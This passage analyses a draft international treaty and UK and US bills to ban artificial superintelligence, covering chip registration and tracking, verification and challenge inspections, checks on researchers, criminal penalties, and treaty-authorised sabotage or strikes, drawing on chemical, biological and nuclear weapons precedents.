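Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft control chips in four steps, beginning with declaration. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must give the technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The state must update it at least every 90 days, and broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed.

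States must consolidate these clusters in declared buildings by the same deadline. A large data centre can stay where it is and remain privately owned, but a firm with a few dozen chips in its office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Later moves require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest data centres within days or weeks, but building space for the other chips could take longer.

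Production tracking follows each new chip from the factory to a declared site. If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips. Tracking is practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working even under a lower training cap, because a secret chip factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

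The last step is to monitor what the declared chips do. Owners may run existing models but not train large new ones, and inspectors have to tell the difference without reading everyone's data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most verification methods still needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them and begin immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise rates on-site inspection as established. It classes location checks based on response times as novel, meaning that existing technology would allow them but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server with a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less must be within about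 1,000 kilometres of it.

| Method | What it checks | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Location | Ready now | Needs access to the building |
| Response times | Location | Possible with existing technology | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Factory monitoring | New chips | Feasible now | Does not find chips already sold |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Use | Minor changes to existing equipment | Better distributed training could defeat it |
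| Repeating a sample of declared work | Use | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Could expose secrets |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Use | Under two years to design and test, then retrofitting | Has to withstand attack by a government |

Slow connections hinder training a model far more than running one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit their outside connection to a speed that is enough for text but little else.

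Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which an owner records what every chip did and shows that the unexplained time is too short for an illegal run. The margin for error is small, because 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI cap in 28 hours, about 4 per cent of a month. If the illegal run could be spread over a year, the owner would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the chips' time. For 100,000 H100s, the unexplained share would have to be ten times smaller.

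### The chips nobody declares

All four steps assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the cap falls. Satellite images can reveal a site with 10,000 H100s, mainly because its cooling equipment is far too large for an ordinary building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

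Paper records help more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Even a 99 per cent complete inventory would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

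Scher and colleagues therefore reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It also grows every year without a treaty, as more chips are made that somebody will later have to find.

### Checking on researchers

Article IX deals with the restricted research listed in Article VIII. Each state would create or choose a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain what is forbidden and impose penalties. The agency would also give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. It could deal with a professor who broke the rules, but would be little use if its own government were secretly doing the banned research.

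The draft therefore adds international checks. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. The interviewee's home state could observe to prevent misconduct. That protects researchers from foreign officials but makes it harder for them to criticize their own government. UN inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, although the Security Council had given them the right to hold interviews without Iraqi observers. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that about 11 people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although the refusals had looked like concealment.

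Officials could also monitor where such researchers work. The version of *Article IX* on If Anyone Builds It's website covers their "employment status and whereabouts", but the November version drops "whereabouts". Job records can reveal a pattern, such as twenty former OpenAI engineers joining the same obscure defence contractor. Researchers who stop publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. This sign would be less useful under an AI ban, because most researchers would have stopped publishing such work to obey the law.

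The United States and China would station permanent auditors at selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests that AI tools could do much of the auditing by reading a company's code and reporting only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the tools had been given all the code. Neither human nor automated auditors could monitor an organisation that nobody had identified.

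Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective of 28 possible methods for detecting projects that nobody has identified, and both are available now. Article X of the MIRI draft protects people who report a violation in good faith, and their family members and close associates. It forbids dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop a report, requires states to offer asylum, and makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the treaty.

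Asylum is the most important of these protections, because a government hiding an ASI project is unlikely to protect the person who exposes it. The ban on prosecution would need new national laws, because an American official who told the technical body about a classified project could otherwise be charged under the Espionage Act. The draft offers no reward, partly because people might see payment as bribing citizens to betray their country. Scher is more open to rewards and cites the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

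### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues argue that checking for banned research is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggest that only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Around a million work for the main chip and hardware companies, and probably several million to tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

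The smaller figures are rough. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' publications, then raised the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The estimate of hundreds is based on common belief and an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget.

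Even so, inspectors could manage these numbers. Suppose they interviewed each person twice a year and one team could hold 250 interviews a year.

| Group | People | Interview teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 40 |
| Attendees of leading AI conferences | 70,000 | 560 |
| People with basic technical knowledge, taking 10 million as an example | 10,000,000 | 80,000 |

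Forty teams, or even 560, would be affordable for a treaty meant to prevent human extinction. The figures therefore support the claim that officials could keep track of today's leading researchers, but officials might still miss a secret project that hired people who are not on the list. A ban lasting decades would also give a government time to train new researchers.

A violation might need very few people. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort is proportional to staff, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 of the 5,000 people, about as many as Scher and colleagues consider critical today. They also concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers.

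The number of experts would also matter less once AI systems can do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden chips again.

### Biopreparat

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and AI chips. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest reason for doubt. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In April 1974, less than a year before the convention took effect, it created Biopreparat, an agency that officially served civilian industry. Biopreparat's scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. The agency employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at five major military research institutes and a network of other sites. That is six to eight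 times the estimated technical staff of the top AI companies.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the site. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed it to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

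The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described it as ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992.

A secret AI project could be easier to detect than Biopreparat was. Biopreparat could buy fermenters that vaccine makers also used, and no treaty body counted them, whereas the MIRI draft would track AI chips from the factory. Tracking would be less useful against research that needs few chips, and Biopreparat suggests that such research could stay hidden for years. Tens of thousands of people kept that program secret for 15 years, until a senior insider left the country and exposed it. This supports the draft's emphasis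 on asylum, but a defector might not come forward before someone finishes an ASI.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by spring 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, and created an organisation to visit them and investigate suspected violations.

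The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. It said the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The other parties did not go ahead without the United States. In December the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without agreement.

The American objection was partly self-serving, since the United States was running secret biodefence projects, which the *New York Times* revealed six weeks after the rejection. But the argument was serious, and it applies even more to AI research. To rule out a violation, an inspector would have to read enough of a company's code to learn its most valuable secrets, and could easily miss something by reading less.

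Nobody has revived the protocol. The convention binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group has compliance and verification on its agenda for the 2027 review conference, but it had only five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

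### Challenge inspections

Under the MIRI draft, any party may request an inspection of a suspected site based on credible information. If the Executive Council approves, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council must also approve inspections by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops the United States or China from voting on an inspection of its own territory. The two countries best placed to build an ASI could therefore each refuse to be inspected, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council. In the website version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* requires only a majority of the 15-member council set up by *Article III*.

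Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | MIRI draft, website version | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Consensus to approve | Majority to approve | Three-quarters to stop |
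| Can the inspected state vote? | Yes, if on the council | Yes, if on the council | No |
| Timing | Access within 24 hours of approval | Access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | At least 12 hours' notice; access to the site up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| Yearly limit for each state | 20 | 20 | None |

The chemical rule would work well with a council of two. If China asked to inspect an American site, neither country could vote, so nobody could stop the inspection. The yearly limit would prevent either from harassing the other. The United States and China might refuse such a rule, but without it the draft depends on their own spies and satellites. Article X helps by forbidding states to interfere with each other's remote monitoring. It also gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, but guarantees nothing similar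 to other states, so countries such as India or France would have to trust them.

A strong right to inspect may still go unused. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, as Scher notes. None did so even when Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. An accusation damages diplomatic relations, and the accused may answer with one of its own. The convention's routine checks have achieved more. States declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed.

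Challenge inspections work better for finding hidden AI chips than hidden AI research. Nobody can secretly remove 10,000 chips and their cooling plant in a day while foreign officials watch the gate, but a small team can delete its files in minutes. Inspectors also need to know where to look. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s. If one country had 1,000 of them and inspectors visited 20 a year, checking each one once would take 50 years.

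### The surveillance objection

A police state could easily use a system for interviewing scientists and recording where they work. An official could call a critic's research suspicious, demand the critic's files and pass the names of colleagues to the security services. Scher's list of possible methods goes well beyond Article IX to include monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors and sting operations.

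Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the agreement, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a company built an ASI that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, international control and openness would limit the risk of abuse.

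The comparison with a company's ASI is weaker than it looks, because it assumes someone can control the ASI. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere that nobody knows how to build an ASI that can be controlled. If they are right, the main danger is extinction. That may justify some surveillance, but it would not make the surveillance less oppressive for the people under it, including the researchers in Beijing or Texas who would face the interviews.

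Stronger safeguards would answer the objection better. Article IX says sensitive information will be kept confidential "as much" as possible, but it sets no limit on how long officials may keep records and gives researchers no right of appeal. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The treaty could require that approval before any compulsory interview or search, and forbid governments from using the results for anything except enforcing the ban.

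A treaty could also rely on checks on chips wherever possible. Counting the machines in a data centre intrudes much less on private life than following the people who once programmed them. Chip checks will miss some small research projects, but catching every one would require watching a great many innocent people.

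## Turning the ban into criminal law and answering violations

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run cannot punish anyone for it. Weapons treaties usually address a similar problem by requiring each party to pass criminal laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires those laws to cover everyone on a party's territory and its nationals anywhere in the world. The Biological Weapons Convention requires only "any necessary measures" and lets each state choose them. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council ordered every state, whatever treaties it had joined, to pass laws banning non-state groups from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

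A criminal law that copies a treaty's wording can apply to people the negotiators never had in mind. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob and car of a former friend who had had an affair with her husband. The friend burned her thumb, and US federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to cover such a local crime. A national law that copied the MIRI draft's very broad definition of AI would risk similar prosecutions.

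The MIRI draft leaves each state to define the offences and set the sentences. Scher and colleagues say only that penalties for banned research may need to be severe. They suggest that states consider making it a crime against humanity for a researcher to pursue ASI deliberately at everyone else's expense. The International Criminal Court could then try these cases, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, so it would normally have no power over Americans or Chinese people working in their own countries.

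### The British offences

The UK bill would create such offences before any treaty exists. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and had published a full draft online by May 2026. It published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The section numbers and penalties given here come from the May draft, and some may have changed by September. Pinsent Masons' account of the introduced bill describes the same structure, with a ban on ASI, controls on precursors, and large fines or imprisonment.

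Section 7 makes it an offence to develop an ASI, or facilitate its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. Section 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate one, but only if done intentionally. Automating AI research is a separate offence with the same maximum penalties.

The bill defines recklessness more broadly than English criminal law usually does. The law has generally treated people as reckless only if they knew of the risk since 2003, when the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the building might burn. Under section 8, a developer who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk can be guilty, even if they sincerely believed the model was harmless, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have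 considered the risk.

Two presumptions make the offence easier to prove. Suppose a London company updates its coding assistant, which becomes noticeably better at breaking into networks. Hacking is a precursor skill, so the presumption of substantial risk in section 8(2) would apply. If the company had also skipped a compulsory precaution connected with that risk, such as filtering hacking manuals out of the training data, that omission would establish recklessness under section 8(3) unless there was evidence to the contrary. The engineers could then face life imprisonment without proof that the assistant was close to being an ASI.

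Section 8(2), unlike section 8(3), does not say whether the defendant may offer contrary evidence. The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions in criminal cases if they stay within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence, so a British judge would probably let the company rebut this one. Given the possible sentence, the bill should state that the company may do so.

Another drafting error could undermine the precautions. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore them, but section 20 attaches the fine to section 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's duty to review the evidence behind them. Judges can correct an obvious mistake in a statute, but they are reluctant to when the correction would punish somebody.

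### Fines, prison and the destruction of models

Individuals who commit the main offences face up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Britain's Online Safety Act sets the same ceiling. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A developer with a turnover of £40 billion could owe £4 billion, plus about £5.5 million for each further day.

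A fine set as a percentage of turnover does little to deter a company with no turnover. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up founded to build safe superintelligence, at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. A similar British company would face a maximum fine of £18 million, less than its backers might spend on a few weeks of computing. The threat of prison matters far more to such a company. It also partly addresses the lawyer's objection that firms would treat an AGI ban like tax law, since a director cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

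After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture and destruction of the model's weights, training data, specialised code, research records and every copy. Only material that investigators or courts still need is exempt. ControlAI's list also includes hardware and computing infrastructure, so a judge might have to order the destruction of a rented data centre whose owner had done nothing wrong. Destroying the weights makes sense, but the chips could be used for other work. The order also binds only people within the court's jurisdiction, so a copy on a server abroad would survive.

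Trials take years, so the bill gives the Home Secretary three faster powers:

- **Suspension notice:** orders a person to stop an activity or stop using certain equipment. The minister must reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to an ASI.
- **Preservation notice:** forbids a person to delete or alter possible evidence.
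- **Emergency direction:** applies even if nobody has broken the law, when a precursor skill is approaching a level that endangers national security. It lasts at most six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons for each renewal.

A suspension notice has no maximum length and needs no report to Parliament, although it can shut down a business on suspicion. The bill provides no appeal, so the company would have to ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally. Defying any of the three carries at most two years in prison, a fine, or both. Two years is a weak deterrent for someone who thinks they are weeks away from an ASI, though a prosecutor could add a charge under section 7.

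The bill is also meant to encourage honest developers to report breaches. Section 23 requires regulations that protect people who report an accidental breach, provided they took the prescribed measures to avoid one. It also reduces the liability of offenders who give useful information about somebody else before they come under investigation themselves. However, the offences take effect three months after the bill becomes law, while the minister has six months to set up the reporting scheme. During that gap of up to three months, a laboratory that discovered an alarming jump in its model's abilities would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

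### Where the British law stops

Under section 38, the offences cover only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place there. If Google DeepMind's London staff designed a forbidden model and trained it in a Google data centre in Iowa, they would probably have committed an offence, but a British engineer who moved to California and built the same model there would not have.

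Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals and companies abroad, as the convention requires. An AI treaty should impose the same duty, because the people who can build advanced AI are few and move easily between countries. Britain would then have to extend section 38.

Sanders and Casar's bill in the United States sets simpler penalties. People who violate or try to circumvent its prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. Organisations would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate. The new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that companies building or selling other advanced AI would need a charter from the department once the pause ended. Revoking that charter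 would therefore be one way to carry out the corporate penalty.

| | UK bill (May draft) | US bill | UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | Up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover | "Corporate death penalty" | Unlimited fine |
| What happens to the banned thing | Court must order destruction after conviction | Department supervises destruction | Government can seize and destroy it |
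| Nationals acting abroad | Not covered if the work is wholly foreign | No rule in the sponsors' summary | Covered |

The sponsors compare the bill's 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for illegal nuclear weapons work. That maximum matches the sentence for helping a terrorist group's weapons programme, but American law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon. The bill is therefore relatively lenient for something its sponsors consider a threat to humanity.

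The definition also changed before the bill was introduced. The human-level test in the sponsors' summary covered systems that match people, while the bill text, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that outperform people at most tasks. The change matters more because violators could go to prison, and the earlier wording might have criminalized work on models already on sale.

The penalties are partly a response to companies' voluntary promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Some people who could face prison under the law support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*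 (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who back the bill.

### Complaints between states

Criminal law does not help when the offender is a government. The UK bill partly accounts for this in section 34, which requires plans, rehearsed at least every six months, for how the armed forces and other services would respond if someone seemed likely to build an ASI abroad, but it does not specify what they could lawfully do.

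Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of cheating first notifies it. The accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. Even the faster timetable is slow for AI, since 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run before the accused state had to reply at all.

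If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. It can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the sabotage and strikes in Article XII. Taking away chips is a better penalty than most treaties have because it removes the means of repeating the offence. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block a finding that they are in breach. The draft does not provide for suspending voting rights, and the other parties have few such rights to lose.

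The chemical convention gives more power to its members as a whole. Their conference can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. These powers, which Syria tested for a decade, require a two-thirds vote, and no state has a veto.

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2013 | Syria joined the convention after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes | Foreign ships had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014 |
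| April 2014 | Government helicopters began dropping chlorine on opposition towns | Inspectors confirmed the use of chlorine but had no mandate to name the culprit |
| August 2015 | The Security Council created a team that could name culprits | It blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in April 2017 |
| 2017 | Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February, and Russia blocked the team's renewal that autumn | The team closed |
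| June 2018 | The convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let its own organisation name culprits | In April 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks |
| April 2021 | The parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office | Syria still did not give a full account of its weapons |

Syria lost its vote seven years after the first chlorine attacks, and the loss meant little to a government fighting for survival. After President Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, far more than his government had declared. The conference's votes did get round the Russian veto and establish who was responsible. Under the MIRI draft, India or Brazil would have no such vote if Washington and Beijing were protecting each other or a friendly country.

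The episode also offers some evidence that threats of force can work. Syria surrendered most of its stockpile within a year when it feared an American attack. Later strikes achieved less. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and a year later Britain and France joined it in hitting three more sites, but Syria kept its hidden programme.

### Sabotage and strikes under Article XII

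Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, that is working towards an ASI or intends to do so imminently. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on data centres. The evidence must be credible and the action necessary and proportionate. States should use force only as a last resort and, except in urgent cases, should first try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

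Under the article, an attacker must minimise harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and targets, say what would make it stop, and stop when the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or try to change a government. In return, the other parties promise not to treat an action that complies with the article as aggression or retaliate for it.

Enforcement of these limits is weak. Any party can attack without asking the council first. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The exception for "time-sensitive situations" could also excuse a state from trying sanctions in almost every case, because a large cluster can finish an illegal run in days.

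Article XII applies to activities "aimed at" developing ASI, but the deeming clause in Article II presumes that aim in any unauthorised training above the limits, which makes the trigger wider than it looks. The weather agency that trained an oversized forecasting model would therefore have met the first condition for a military attack. Bombing it would be disproportionate, but a presumption that is acceptable for an inspection or a fine should not help to justify an air strike. Article XII should exclude the deeming clause and require real evidence of an attempt to build an ASI.

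### Whether self-defence covers it

The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two accepted exceptions: action that the Security Council authorises, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and a government that trains a model in its own data centre has not used force against anyone.

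Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike on a training run with weeks left would not meet that standard, because there would still be time to deliberate.

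The best legal argument for the drafters is that imminence should mean the last chance to prevent an attack, however far off the attack is. Defence might be impossible once someone switches on a hostile ASI, so the last chance would come during training or earlier. Some lawyers accept this reasoning for nuclear weapons. But the argument assumes an enemy who has decided to attack, and the builders of a misaligned ASI might expect it to cure diseases. If one state's dangerous accident counted as an armed attack on its neighbours, states could lawfully bomb one another's virus laboratories.

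A treaty cannot make such attacks lawful just by declaring them so, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over those in other treaties. States outside the agreement would not have consented to being attacked, and they cannot violate articles they never accepted, although Article XII is worded as if they could. Parties might be held to their consent, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can agree years in advance to let others attack it. The African Union's founding treaty comes closest to this kind of advance consent, since it allows intervention in a member state to stop genocide, but only the union's assembly, not an individual member, can make that decision.

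The Security Council offers a sounder legal basis, because it can authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. Authorisation needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members. Two of those five would be the treaty's leaders, so they would have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to veto. Neither leader could obtain authorisation against the other, because each has a veto.

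### Iraq and Iran

Governments have attacked weapons programmes before, and other states have not always accepted their reasons. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor and called it self-defence. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with American support. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British bombing in December 1998 after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors. It is a poor precedent for Article XII because the two governments claimed authority from earlier Security Council resolutions, not a general right to prevent weapons development. They used a similar argument for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, later called illegal.

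The attacks on Iran are closer to what the drafters have in mind. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. On 13 June 2025 Israel began air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel said it was acting at the last moment to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence.

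Many international lawyers rejected these claims. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so an attack with one could hardly be imminent. Defenders of Israel replied that the two countries were already at war, having fired missiles at each other in 2024, so Israel did not need to justify each new strike. A country that bombed a data centre in a state it was at peace with could not use that argument.

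Unlike in 1981, the Security Council did not condemn the strikes, and the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Some governments may be growing more tolerant of preventive attacks. But the United States could have vetoed any condemnation, and China, the other founder of the proposed agreement, condemned the strikes.

The strikes damaged buildings and equipment but made verification harder. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on an AI project could create similar uncertainty. It could destroy chips, which take years to replace, but the developers may have copied the model weights elsewhere, and the country would not welcome inspectors afterwards.

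### The case for writing force into the treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and a threat deters better when everyone knows what will trigger it. They have in mind a government that wants ASI and does not believe the warnings about extinction, but might still fear losing its data centres. Stating the threat also let them limit it. They argue that no agreement could stop a state from acting to protect itself anyway.

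One objection is that the clause would deter states from joining. A government would have to tell its parliament that foreign powers could bomb its territory based on their own reading of the evidence, and that it had promised not to retaliate. A state that stayed out could still be attacked, but it would keep its right to object. China, whose membership is essential, has opposed outside intervention in other states' affairs for decades. The threat is also least believable against the two countries best able to build an ASI, since an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

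The drafters are right that leaving force out of the treaty would not remove the danger of an attack, and written limits are worth having. The article could keep those limits without claiming a new right to use force. It could commit parties to a fixed series of sanctions, starting with the loss of chips, and to supporting a referral to the Security Council if the sanctions failed. It could allow sabotage or seizure only on the territory of parties that had expressly agreed to it, after a vote that excluded the accuser and the accused. Any state that went further would have to justify its actions under the ordinary law of self-defence, without the treaty's approval.

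## Who joins, who objects, and how the ban ends

These inspections and penalties would apply only once enough states had joined for the treaty to take effect. A treaty's final articles normally set that condition, along with the rules for leaving. The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force, although several of its deadlines, including the 120 days for registering AI chips, are counted from the date the treaty takes effect.

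### When the ban takes effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only eleven, but those states had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states it names. It is not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it.

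A rule like the ozone treaty's would not work for AI, because one country has most of the computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15, so a ban that required ratification by states with two-thirds of that capacity could take effect without China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better model. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and took effect within two years. An AI treaty could name the United States and China and require a modest number of others. It should name as few states as possible, since any named state can block the treaty by not ratifying it.

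The wait also gives developers a reason to hurry, because the MIRI draft lets them keep models trained before it takes effect. The Vienna Convention allows states to apply part of a treaty provisionally before it binds them, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. If signatories applied the training cap from the day they signed, developers would gain much less by rushing.

### Reasons to join

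The MIRI draft's main inducement to join is access to hardware. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Beyond the presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties, Article VI forbids parties to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, unless the treaty's technical body authorises the sale. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011, and ordinary phones and cars contain such chips. The article does not specify whether selling a phone counts as selling the chip inside it.

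Countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that a stricter version could cut off that access too. Joining would cost little, because the Executive Council's members would pay the regular budget.

Older treaties have used trade in the same way. Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties from trading certain weapons precursors with countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties, and from 1990 it had a fund to help developing countries pay to comply. The MIRI draft has no such fund, so a poorer country that had just built a data centre would have to pay to move or monitor it.

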